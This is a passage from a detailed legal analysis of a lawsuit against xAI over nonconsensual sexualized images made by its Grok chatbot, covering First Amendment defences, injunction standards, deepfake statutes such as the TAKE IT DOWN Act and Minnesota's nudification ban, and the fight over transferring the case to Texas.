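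It is also possible that nobody is speaking in the constitutional sense. The judge in *Garcia* was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Crowell & Moring note that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where she asked whether a platform that lets AI decide which posts are hateful is still carrying out a human editorial choice. The doubt is greater for a single picture that no one at xAI saw before it was posted. Leaving out a filter looks more like a human choice, but it is harder to see what message that choice expressed.

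Even if the pictures are speech, St. Clair can argue that her claims rest on general rules that apply to every manufacturer. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers for breaking a promise of confidentiality, because the rule they had broken was not aimed at the press. xAI would answer that the alleged defect is allowing a certain kind of picture, so the rule in practice depends on content. That argument is more convincing against a claim that Grok's images were offensive than against a claim that Grok edited photographs of a person who had told it to stop.

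St. Clair's fame is a particular problem for her emotional-distress claim. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the magazine had published a parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. The Court held that a public figure can recover for emotional distress caused by such a publication only if it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or made with reckless disregard for the truth. St. Clair may well be a public figure, since she has a million followers and a career in political commentary.

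Grok allegedly told St. Clair that one image was meant as a joke, so xAI could compare it to the parody in *Hustler v. Falwell*. But that decision protected satire about public figures, and a realistic picture that merely undresses St. Clair hardly seems to comment on her politics. The swastikas are harder to distinguish from satire, because a user might claim that they were a political insult.

### Child abuse images, obscenity and defamation

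Sexual images of children fall largely outside the First Amendment under *New York v. Ferber* (1982). In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court protected some images of children who did not exist, but it did not rule on altered photographs of real children. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), where a man had put girls' faces on the bodies of adult women, the Second Circuit held that the images had no protection because they harmed identifiable children.

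*Hotaling* helps St. Clair with the image that Grok allegedly made from a photograph of her at 14, because the image shows a real, recognizable child. But child pornography must show sexually explicit conduct, which includes a lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area. A picture of a child in swimwear does not automatically qualify, so the court would have to examine the pose and what the image emphasizes.

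Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a shameful interest in sex by local standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Swimwear pictures would not meet this test. Some of the more explicit images in the complaint might, but St. Clair would have to prove it for each image.

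St. Clair's reported counts do not include defamation, which requires a false statement of fact. It would be hard to show that a picture makes such a statement when viewers can see that Grok altered it, though a copy seen out of context may be different. As a public figure, she would also have to prove that xAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Many of the images she describes may therefore fall outside all three exceptions, because they show an adult, are not obscene and are obviously fake. They may still be restricted. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual pictures without consent because it was narrow enough to survive the strictest constitutional review. That case involved real pictures, which exposed something private. For fabricated images, a court would have to rely more on the victim's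 dignity and her control over her own likeness.

Rulings on election deepfakes may not help xAI much. Fortune (2026) reports that California's law was blocked on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had survived up to that point. A commentator on MPR News (2026) thought a law on intimate images would be much easier to defend, because the California law restricted political speech. xAI is nevertheless using the First Amendment to challenge Minnesota's ban on undressing tools.

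### "Not our content" and "our speech"

In *Patterson*, the majority thought that Section 230 and the First Amendment together gave the social media companies a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" result. Section 230 protected them if the posts they recommended were other people's information, and the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own expression, as in *Anderson*.

A free speech defence would protect xAI less than Section 230 immunity would. Section 230 immunity ends a claim even when the material is unlawful, but the First Amendment does not give speakers general immunity for their own words. A newspaper, for example, has a constitutional right to publish but can still be liable for libel. If xAI says Grok's images are its own speech, it gives up Section 230 immunity and has to show that each image falls outside the exceptions to First Amendment protection and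 that the limits on liability for speech bar each tort claim.

Federal procedure allows a defendant to plead inconsistent defences, so xAI can deny that the pictures are its content and argue that, if the judge disagrees, they are protected speech. It could also avoid the contradiction by arguing that the pictures are users' speech, which it has a right to carry. *Sullivan* protected a newspaper that had printed an advertisement written by other people. But xAI would then have to show that users created the pictures, which is the weakest part of its case under Section 230.

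More promisingly, xAI could claim Grok's design as its own expression and attribute each picture to the user who asked for it. But St. Clair's main claim is about the design. If the design is xAI's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it as someone else's information, and xAI would have to rely on the First Amendment alone. xAI would also be telling a jury that it chose Grok's guardrails deliberately, which St. Clair wants to prove.

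xAI's own filings show the difficulty. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from the Colorado case, calls AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression", as if the expression belonged to the people using them. In the same case, according to KYGO, the company argued that Colorado "cannot alter xAI's message". Meanwhile it has sued a user over what he made with Grok, and The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) notes that victims are arguing in other cases that the company is responsible.

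St. Clair can quote these statements, but they probably do not bind xAI in her case. Courts generally hold a party to an earlier position only if another court has accepted it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows the Colorado case on hold, with no ruling on the speech claim by mid-November 2026.

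## The restraining order and the statutes that ban the same images

When St. Clair sued, she also asked for a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, because damages could compensate her only after a trial and Grok might produce many more images of her before then. According to the Free Press Journal's *Mother Of Elon Musk's Child Sues xAI Over Her Explicit Images* (2026), the restraining order would bar Grok from creating images that digitally undress her. Newsday describes a broader request for orders immediately barring xAI from allowing any more deepfakes of her.

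The order's wording would affect which images it stopped. St. Clair told Nolan in late January that people were also producing pictures of her being burned. An order against images that undress her would not stop those, while an order against every deepfake of her would also stop harmless jokes about a well-known commentator.

### The test for emergency relief

A federal restraining order usually lasts for up to 14 days at first, while a preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. Judges apply almost the same test to both. The Supreme Court set it out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), under which St. Clair has to show that:

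1. She is likely to win on a claim that would justify the order.
2. Without the order, she is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which means harm that a later award of money could not properly repair.
3. The balance of hardships between her and xAI favours an order.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

Showing that she is likely to succeed is the weakest part of St. Clair's request, because many of the legal questions about Grok are new. Under an easier test that the Second Circuit preserved in *Citigroup Global Markets v. VCG* (2010), a plaintiff who raises serious questions about the merits can get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips decidedly in her favour. But the court demands stronger proof when an order would make a defendant do something new. xAI could argue that this higher standard applies because an order to stop making these images would require it to build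 a filter.

St. Clair has a better case on irreparable harm. A jury can award damages for humiliation, but money won't delete a picture that strangers have saved. She would still need evidence that more images are likely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an injunction without showing that they were likely to choke him again.

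Delay can also undermine a claim of urgency. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), the Second Circuit overturned an injunction in a dispute over bank names, partly because Citibank had waited more than ten weeks to ask for it. If the first image of St. Clair dates from January 2025, xAI can argue that she waited a year, although she could reply that the surge began only in December 2025.

An order seems likely to cause xAI little hardship. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company's acceptable-use rules prohibit users from nudifying real people or placing their likenesses in sexual settings. The order would make xAI enforce its own rule for one person. xAI is probably more worried that thousands of other people would ask for the same protection.

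### What happened to the request

St. Clair's lawyers told The Independent that they notified xAI of the request in advance, as New York law requires, and that xAI then filed its Texas suit preemptively. xAI also moved her case to federal court. Mealey's reported on 20 January that the judge there had denied her motion for both orders but had told xAI to show cause, or explain, why relief should not be granted. St. Clair therefore still had a chance of an injunction, though not immediately. The judge also asked why the case should not move to Texas.

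The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) listed a telephone conference in the case for 9 February before Judge Carter but did not give its subject. There is no reported answer from xAI on the injunction and no reported ruling on it since the January order.

By July, the dispute over where the case should be heard had taken priority over the request for a restraining order. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a New York judge refused to pause the case's transfer to Texas while St. Clair asked the Second Circuit to intervene. If the case moves, a Texas judge could have to decide the request. Federal courts there generally require a substantial likelihood of success and do not offer the Second Circuit's easier alternative standard. St. Clair would also need recent evidence, because images from January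 are weak evidence of what Grok is likely to do now.

### Making Grok refuse one person

xAI could detect copies of St. Clair's photographs that other people upload by storing a digital fingerprint of each picture she submits and comparing new uploads with those fingerprints. This method can detect resized or slightly altered copies, but not photographs she hasn't submitted, such as one a stranger takes in the street.

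Face matching would cover new photographs. The software would convert each uploaded face into a set of numbers and measure how close they were to the numbers for St. Clair's face. At the height of the surge, Grok's account posted about 490,000 images a day. If each came from a photograph of one person, and the system mistook one stranger in 100,000 for St. Clair, it would wrongly flag about five images a day. xAI would need to block only the sexualized edits among them.

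The harm to privacy would be greater, because xAI would have to scan everyone's face to protect one woman. Illinois, for example, lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without written consent. xAI would also have to screen requests for St. Clair's name, since a user might ask for a picture of her without uploading a photograph.

xAI's own suit against Minnesota provides the best evidence that it could obey a targeted order. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites a company declaration that xAI can selectively disable the nudification feature. Ticong reports that xAI says it has done so for users in Minnesota, where it now moderates over 10 percent more image-editing prompts. These controls depend on where the user is, not on who is in the picture, so they do not prove that xAI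 can recognize St. Clair. But they make it hard for xAI to claim that it cannot separate undressing from the rest of what Grok does.

### Whether an order is still needed

xAI could argue that its January restrictions made the request moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute for the court to decide. A defendant that stops voluntarily has a heavy burden on this point. Under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), it must make absolutely clear that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again.

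The January restrictions fell well short of that, because they did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

xAI may have stronger evidence now. It says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 for creating child-exploitation images and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI can present these figures as proof that it enforces its rules. St. Clair can cite them as proof that many people still try to misuse Grok, and perhaps succeed. They do not show how often Grok sexualizes adults, or whether anyone is still targeting her.

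### Checking that xAI obeys

A judge would also need a way to check whether xAI was complying. Testing the filter would mean trying to get Grok to make sexual images of St. Clair. She might let an expert do this under court supervision with photographs of her as an adult, but no responsible expert would try it with her childhood photographs. The judge could instead require regular sworn reports from xAI and let a neutral specialist examine its logs.

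A filter will sometimes make mistakes, but one missed picture would not automatically put xAI in contempt of court. In the Second Circuit, a court can hold a defendant in contempt only if the order is clear, the proof of a violation is clear and convincing, and the defendant has not made reasonable, diligent efforts to comply.

Federal rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. St. Clair's lawyers would have to decide whether "undress" includes putting her in swimwear, as several of the reported images do. The order would bind xAI and people acting with it, but not the strangers who request the images.

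### Stopping pictures in advance

An injunction against future images could also be a prior restraint, a court order that stops speech before publication. The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), also involved nuisance law. Officials used a state law against "public nuisance" newspapers to shut down one that accused them of tolerating gangsters. The Supreme Court held this was unconstitutional censorship, although the state could still punish libel after publication.

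Judges remain wary of such orders. In *Comedy Club Can't Get Injunction Blocking Claims of Sexual Assault*, Volokh quotes a New York club that had failed to stop a critic's accusations. The club said restraining orders against alleged defamation were "extremely difficult" to obtain in the state. As a losing litigant, the club is a weak authority, but its description of the law is fair.

St. Clair could rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which Minnesota cites in its brief against xAI. The Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. St. Clair could ask the court to disable a function of Grok on the same grounds. The comparison is imperfect because that function makes pictures, and a filter for sexual pictures has to examine what they show.

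The court could avoid judging content by barring Grok from editing any photograph of St. Clair, but that would also block political satire. An order limited to realistic sexual images would restrict less speech. The constitutional objection would also be weaker if a court had found the images unlawful after a trial. In January the judge had only a new complaint and a few days to consider it.

### New York's civil action

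Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law, which legislators passed in 2020, lets people depicted in some fake sexual images sue anyone who discloses, disseminates or publishes those images. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that the person depicted did not consent. Labelling the image as fake is no defence. A court can award compensation, punitive damages and legal fees, and can issue an injunction.

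This law could apply to xAI as a publisher, since Grok's own account allegedly posted the images. St. Clair's reports to X would help prove that the company had reason to know she did not consent. But the law covers only realistic nudity and sexual conduct, so most swimwear pictures fall outside it. It also defines the material as part of an audiovisual work, and xAI could argue that this excludes still pictures.

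Her reported claim for violation of statutory privacy rights could rest on this section or on the older sections 50 and 51, which prohibit using a living person's picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 also allows an injunction. Neither section requires nudity, but St. Clair would have to show that a reply from Grok's account was a commercial use of her picture.

### The federal laws

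The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real pictures. The maximum prison sentence for publishing an image of an adult is two years.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that mainly host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and victims cannot collect damages under the Act, as Baldocchi points out.

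If the removal duty had existed in January, X would have had two days to act on any valid request from St. Clair about an intimate image. She says much of the material stayed up for more than a week. But the definition of an intimate image generally requires exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit conduct, so it too excludes most swimwear pictures. The duty also does not prevent Grok from making a new image, and a different image requires another request.

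The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, two days before St. Clair filed her complaint, and it was still pending in the House of Representatives in early 2026. According to Baldocchi, victims could collect between $150,000 and $250,000 from people who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit the images. That description fits a user who asks Grok to undress someone. A victim suing xAI would have to prove what the company knew about a picture its software made in seconds without any employee seeing it.

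### Minnesota's ban on the tool

The Minnesota Legislature went further in *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" pictures or doing it for them. To nudify is to create a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate part that the original picture did not show. Another Minnesota statute defines intimate parts to include the breast, buttocks and inner thigh, so the ban can cover some swimwear edits.

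The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times her losses, as well as punitive damages and an injunction. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. The law exempts tools that depend on a user's technical or artistic skill, such as ordinary photo-editing software, and leaves Section 230 unchanged.

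The ban is close to what St. Clair wants from product liability law, but she cannot use it for the images in her complaint because it covers only claims that arise on or after 1 August 2026, when it took effect. It also gives courts jurisdiction only when the plaintiff or defendant resides in Minnesota.

### *xAI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and asked two days later for an emergency order to block the law. Its main argument is overbreadth, which means that a law restricts too much protected speech compared with the speech it may lawfully restrict. According to TechSpot, xAI says the ban could cover pictures of shirtless men, harmless swimwear images, and a picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. It calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 illegal images could owe $50 billion.

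xAI also objects that the law holds it liable for users' conduct without proof of fault, and that it makes no exception for people who consent. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that parody is safe because the ban covers only images realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. It added that satirists can still use Photoshop, and that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one.

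The reply about consent is weak, because it does not explain why the state may ban a harmless way of making a lawful picture. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law could penalize xAI when someone edits a photograph of himself and likes the result. It also reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one. St. Clair's request largely avoids the problem of consensual edits, because it concerns one person who has said she does not consent.

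Judge Donovan Frank of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected both of xAI's requests without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. On 31 July, he refused a restraining order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and he wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason. A press release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes his view that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm". Ticong reports that Frank also found no proof that fines or lost business were likely soon. By then xAI had changed Grok for Minnesota users, which weakened its case for emergency relief.

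Frank also found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later in the case.

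St. Clair could cite these findings to show that her order would serve the public interest, though hers is a private request and Frank was weighing a statute with nearly unanimous support. If she let her request sit for months, xAI could quote Frank's reasoning about delay, which defeated xAI in Minnesota.

xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, on the day of the September ruling. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists no later decision. Recent rulings suggest that xAI will have difficulty. In February the same appeals court refused to block Minnesota's election-deepfake law because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited less than three months, so it can distinguish that case. But in *Maixner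 v. Eidsness* (2026), which Minnesota cites in its brief, the court overturned an injunction because the plaintiffs had not separately proved irreparable harm, even though the trial judge thought their free-speech claim would probably succeed.

### Reaching the maker of the tool

| Law | Who may be liable | Swimwear edits | Who can enforce it | Images from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York section 52-c | Whoever shares or publishes the image | Generally not covered | Person depicted | Covered |
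| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal ban | Whoever knowingly publishes the image | Generally not covered | Federal prosecutors | Covered |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Platforms that mainly host users' posts | Generally not covered | Federal Trade Commission | Covered only if still online after 19 May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Whoever knowingly makes, shares or solicits the image | Generally not covered | Person depicted | Not yet law in early 2026 |
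| Minnesota's ban | Owner or controller of the tool | Sometimes covered | Attorney general or person depicted | Not covered |
| St. Clair's tort claims | Maker and operator of the tool | Covered if the claims succeed | Person harmed | Covered |

Tort law is therefore the main way for a New Yorker harmed in January 2026 to hold xAI responsible for how it built Grok. Section 52-c might make the company pay for publishing an explicit image, but it does not require a safer image generator. It also offers little help if Grok sends the image privately to the user who requested it. The design claim covers xAI's decision to offer the tool without a safeguard, wherever the image went afterward.

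Minnesota's brief explains why laws on publication and removal miss many cases. Someone has to find the image, the website has to have a removal process, and prosecutors have to identify the person responsible. More than half of victims do not know who that is, according to testimony cited in the brief. Jessica Guistolise told legislators that a friend had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account to make pornographic images. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. A removal duty does not help when the images stay on the computer of the person who made them.

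Tort law can also be more precise than Minnesota's statute. The legislature had to write one rule for every user and every picture, which led to the dispute over consensual edits and satire. A jury in St. Clair's case would decide whether xAI acted unreasonably toward a woman who had told it to stop. But developers would learn what the law required of them only after the verdict, whereas Minnesota announced its rule and penalty in advance.

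## The move to Texas and how it could change the claims

Most of the reported litigation since January 2026 has been about where St. Clair's case should be heard. xAI says she agreed to sue only in Texas, and in June a federal court in New York ordered the case transferred there. The move could affect her claims because a Texas judge might apply Texas tort law, which gives less protection to people whose main injury is emotional.

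### Two lawsuits on one day

St. Clair filed her complaint in a New York state court on 15 January. xAI's lawyers moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan later that day, a step known as removal. A defendant can usually do this without the plaintiff's consent if the parties are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Removal does not change which tort law applies, because a federal judge must apply state law to a state-law claim.

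The same day, X.AI LLC, another company in the group, sued St. Clair for breach of contract in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) lists the suit as No. 7:26-cv-00005, before Judge Reed O'Connor. It is a separate case, although news reports called it a countersuit. xAI claimed damages of more than $75,000, but that is the threshold for this kind of federal case, so the figure gives little indication of what the company thinks it lost.

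In its complaint, as quoted by TheWrap, xAI accuses St. Clair of having "declared her intention to sue" in New York. This fits her lawyers' account that they gave xAI notice and the company then filed first. When two suits overlap, federal courts often favour the earlier one, but they can make an exception if the first party to file rushed to court because the other was about to sue. xAI can answer that a person may breach a contract by announcing that she will not honour it.

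Carrie Goldberg, St. Clair's lawyer, called the Texas suit a "jolting" move that she had never seen a defendant make, according to an Associated Press report in KSL NewsRadio's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company* (2026). In April St. Clair asked the Texas court to throw it out. According to Curley's *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says* (2026), she called the suit "jurisdictional bullying" in her filing and accused xAI of trying to weaponize a forum selection clause, a contract term that sets which courts must hear disputes.

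Her objection has some force even if the clause is valid. A company can enforce such a clause by asking the court where the plaintiff sued to transfer the case. By suing St. Clair separately, xAI made her defend a second case and risk owing damages for bringing the first. xAI's best answer is that a transfer does not repay its legal fees in New York. But American courts usually make each side pay its own lawyers, and they disagree about whether the cost of litigating in the wrong court counts as contract damages.

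In August xAI urged the Texas court to deny St. Clair's request to dismiss the suit, arguing that she had violated terms of service she signed, according to Law360. There is no reported ruling on the request.

### The transfer order and the petition

The New York court enforced the clause on 23 June, according to PPC Land (2026), which also reports that St. Clair conceded she had seen the terms. News coverage does not explain how the court dealt with her other arguments.

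A transfer order does not end a case, so the losing side generally cannot appeal it immediately. St. Clair instead asked the Second Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order from a higher court that corrects a lower one. Courts rarely grant these writs. In an unrelated case, *In Re* (2026), the Second Circuit denied one to a woman who had not shown that she had no other adequate way to get relief, that her right to the writ was "clear and indisputable", and that the writ was appropriate. St. Clair therefore has to show more than that the transfer was probably a mistake.

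St. Clair also asked the New York judge to pause the transfer while the Second Circuit considered her petition. Mealey's reported on 8 July that the judge refused because St. Clair had not shown that the petition was likely to succeed.

The refusal could matter a great deal, because a court may lose its power over a case once another court has the case. McKool Smith's *5th Circ. Venue Transfer Cases Highlight Mandamus Limits* (2024) describes a dispute between Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and the National Labor Relations Board, in which SpaceX wanted to keep a case in Texas. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reasoned that a transfer is complete when the new court dockets the case, not when the old court sends the file. If the Texas court dockets St. Clair's case before the Second Circuit rules, her petition may come too late.

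No ruling has been reported on the petition, or in either lawsuit since xAI's August filing. The June order is the latest known decision on where her claims should be heard.

### Why courts enforce these clauses

The leading case on forum-selection clauses, which set where lawsuits must be filed, is *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013). Atlantic Marine, a Virginia construction company, hired a Texas firm, J-Crew Management, to work on a project in Texas. Their contract required disputes to be heard in Virginia courts, but J-Crew sued in Texas. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges should enforce a valid forum-selection clause in all but the most unusual cases.

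Without a forum-selection clause, a judge weighs the convenience of the parties and witnesses and gives some weight to the plaintiff's choice of court. Under *Atlantic Marine*, a judge does neither if the plaintiff agreed to sue elsewhere, because the court treats the parties as having settled convenience in advance. St. Clair's New York City residence therefore helps her little. The judge can still consider public concerns, such as crowded courts or a community's interest in deciding a local dispute, but they rarely outweigh a contract.

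The Supreme Court assumed that the clause was valid, so *Atlantic Marine* applies only once a court has found a binding agreement. The Second Circuit's test, from *Phillips v. Audio Active* (2007), has four parts:

1. The company reasonably communicated the clause to the person resisting it.
2. The clause is mandatory, meaning that it requires a particular court and does not merely permit it.
3. It covers the claims and the parties in the case.
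4. The person resisting it has not shown that enforcement would be unreasonable or unjust.

St. Clair conceded that she saw the terms, so the first part is hard to contest, and a clause that sends disputes "exclusively" to certain courts is mandatory. Her better arguments are that the clause doesn't cover her claims and that it is unfair.

### Claims by the person in the picture

St. Clair told Nolan that the terms do not apply because her claims are about nonconsensual images and do not depend on how she used X. This argument is serious because a woman who had never opened an X account could bring nearly all the same claims, and the terms would not bind her.

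*Phillips* gives her some support. A musician had signed a recording contract that sent proceedings arising out of it to England. The Second Circuit sent his contract claim there but let him pursue his copyright claims in New York, because his rights as a songwriter did not come from the contract. St. Clair's right not to have strangers sexualize her photographs does not come from X's terms either. In *Varia Holdings LLC v. Apple Inc* (2025), a judge in the Eastern District of New York refused a transfer because the forum clause in a nondisclosure agreement did not apply to the plaintiff's claims.

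However, xAI's clause is worded more broadly. The version recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to terms of service, covers all disputes "related to these Terms, the Service". That wording seems to date from April 2026, after St. Clair sued. But since November 2024, X's terms have covered disputes over other people's use of the service and what they post there. If those terms govern her case, they contradict her argument almost directly.

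Parts of her complaint also concern her own dealings with X as a customer. She says X removed her subscription, took away her income from posts and mishandled her reports. These allegations may help her prove recklessness, but they make it harder for her to present herself as a bystander.

St. Clair sued X.AI Holdings Corp., but a different company, X.AI LLC, brought the Texas suit. xAI says in its Texas complaint that her agreement also covers disputes with the company's affiliates. Courts often let closely related companies use such a clause, especially when a user could foresee it.

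### A court far from headquarters

X is based in Bastrop, near Austin, in the Western District of Texas, but its terms require federal suits to go to the Northern District. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) notes that Fort Worth, where the terms send state lawsuits, is about a three-hour drive from Bastrop, and that companies such as Dell, Apple and Microsoft choose courts near their headquarters.

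Musk and X have not explained the choice. Nolan reports that Republican presidents appointed ten of the Northern District's 11 active judges, and that the district assigns cases by the division where they are filed. O'Connor has heard several cases involving X and has owned stock in Musk's company Tesla. He has stepped aside at least once after his holdings drew scrutiny. Law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that X is engaged in "a form of judge shopping".

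That criticism is plausible but may not defeat the clause. The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that a judge should refuse to enforce such a clause if the company admits choosing the court for its sympathetic judges. It adds that no company would admit this, and that a judge should accept any other plausible explanation, such as the location of the company's lawyers. Otherwise federal judges would have to rule on each other's impartiality, which would do more damage than an inconvenient clause.

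St. Clair has a narrower objection to the Texas suit. Its case number starts with 7, the district's code for its Wichita Falls division. According to PPC Land, xAI's 2025 terms required suits "exclusively in the state and federal courts in Tarrant County", which includes Fort Worth but not Wichita Falls. xAI added Wichita County to its terms in April 2026, three months after suing her. If the 2025 wording applies, xAI arguably broke the same clause it accuses her of breaking. The objection probably wouldn't keep her from having to litigate in Texas, because a judge could move the suit to Fort Worth.

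### *Skaggs v. X.AI*

On 13 August 2026, less than two months after the ruling against St. Clair, xAI lost a similar argument in California. Austin Skaggs had brought a proposed class action accusing the company of disclosing Grok users' private information to third parties, and xAI asked to transfer the case to the Northern District of Texas. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused because Skaggs had not had adequate notice of the terms.

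Skaggs had created his account in September 2025. The sign-up page was black, with four buttons for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Below them was a line for people who already had an account, then an empty space, then a grey sentence saying that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. The links in that sentence were white and underlined.

xAI called the sentence a prominent banner directly beneath every button. Freeman answered that a user needs only one button, and that someone creating an account would probably stop reading at the line for existing customers. She was also unimpressed by white links next to light grey text, especially since other white text on the page was not clickable.

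Grok's chat page was no better. The notice that sending a message meant accepting the terms was at the bottom of the page, far below the box where users typed, and the links on the page were not underlined. Freeman accepted that someone who opened an account and used Grok repeatedly should expect some terms to apply, but xAI still had to present them clearly.

According to *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, both sides agreed that the case belonged in Texas if Skaggs had accepted the terms. The court therefore did not decide whether the clause is fair or which claims it covers. Another California judge refused in September to transfer a class action over Grok's images, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

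xAI had cited the ruling against St. Clair, and Freeman distinguished it because St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms. The design of a page matters when a company says that a user should have noticed something. It matters much less when she did notice it. St. Clair can still use *Skaggs* to show that courts do not enforce these clauses automatically, but the decision does not repair the weak point in her own case.

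Other courts have sent users' lawsuits to Texas. In the Southern District of Alabama's *Williams v. X Corp* (2025), the plaintiff described himself as a registered user who had followed the terms. *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (2025), also on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a court held a Connecticut father to the clause even though he had signed up through Google. He had sued over a post about his young daughter. His case is closer to St. Clair's than most, because he too was complaining about what X had allowed someone else to post, and Connecticut is in the Second Circuit. But he had no lawyer, so the court may not have heard the best arguments against the clause.

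### Which state's law would apply

A federal court that hears a state-law claim uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. These rules determine which state's tort law applies when a dispute has connections to several states.

When a case is transferred at the defendant's request, the original state's law, including its choice-of-law rules, normally still applies. The Supreme Court held this in *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964) so that defendants couldn't get more favorable law by changing courts. *Atlantic Marine* made an exception for plaintiffs who sue in violation of a forum selection clause. If the June order stands, a judge in Texas will therefore apply Texas's choice-of-law rules to St. Clair's case instead of New York's.

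New York tort law could still govern her claims. Texas courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to each issue, a test they adopted from the Restatement of Conflict of Laws. For a tort, they consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centred. The importance of each connection matters more than the number of connections.

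St. Clair experienced her distress mainly in New York, where she lives. xAI probably made many of the decisions about Grok in California, where it had its main offices, while X is based in Texas. The parties' relationship took place online and has no obvious centre. Under the Restatement, the law of the place of injury governs personal-injury claims unless another state has a stronger connection, which favours New York law. X's Texas headquarters seem unlikely to outweigh that, since xAI designed Grok.

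New York's choice-of-law rules would probably have led to the same result. When states' laws on conduct conflict, New York courts usually apply the law of the state where the injury occurred. Losing those rules may therefore matter less than it first appears.

The contract is a bigger threat to St. Clair, because a company's terms can choose the governing law as well as the court. Texas courts read such clauses closely. In *Stier v. Reading & Bates* (1999), an offshore worker's contract had a clause applying Texas law to its interpretation and enforcement. The Texas Supreme Court held that the clause did not cover his personal injury claims, because he was not asking the court to interpret or enforce the contract.

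X's terms are broader, applying Texas law to any dispute between the company and the user, which could easily include torts. If xAI can rely on them, it has a good argument that Texas law governs every claim. If the relevant terms apply Texas law only to the agreement itself, *Stier* helps St. Clair.

Under *DeSantis v. Wackenhut* (1990), a Texas court will not apply the law chosen in a contract, even under a broad clause, if another state has a materially greater interest in the issue, that state's law would otherwise govern, and the chosen law would violate one of that state's fundamental policies. St. Clair could argue that New York's statute on fake sexual images expresses such a policy. That argument would be most convincing for her statutory privacy claim. It would be harder to argue that New York's ordinary negligence rules are fundamental policy just because they are more generous.

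### New York and Texas compared

The table assumes that Texas law governs each claim in full. A judge could instead apply it only to some issues.

| Claim | New York | Texas | Effect on St. Clair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Weighs risk against usefulness and requires a feasible safer design | Similar balance, with a statute that defines the safer design | Slightly weaker |
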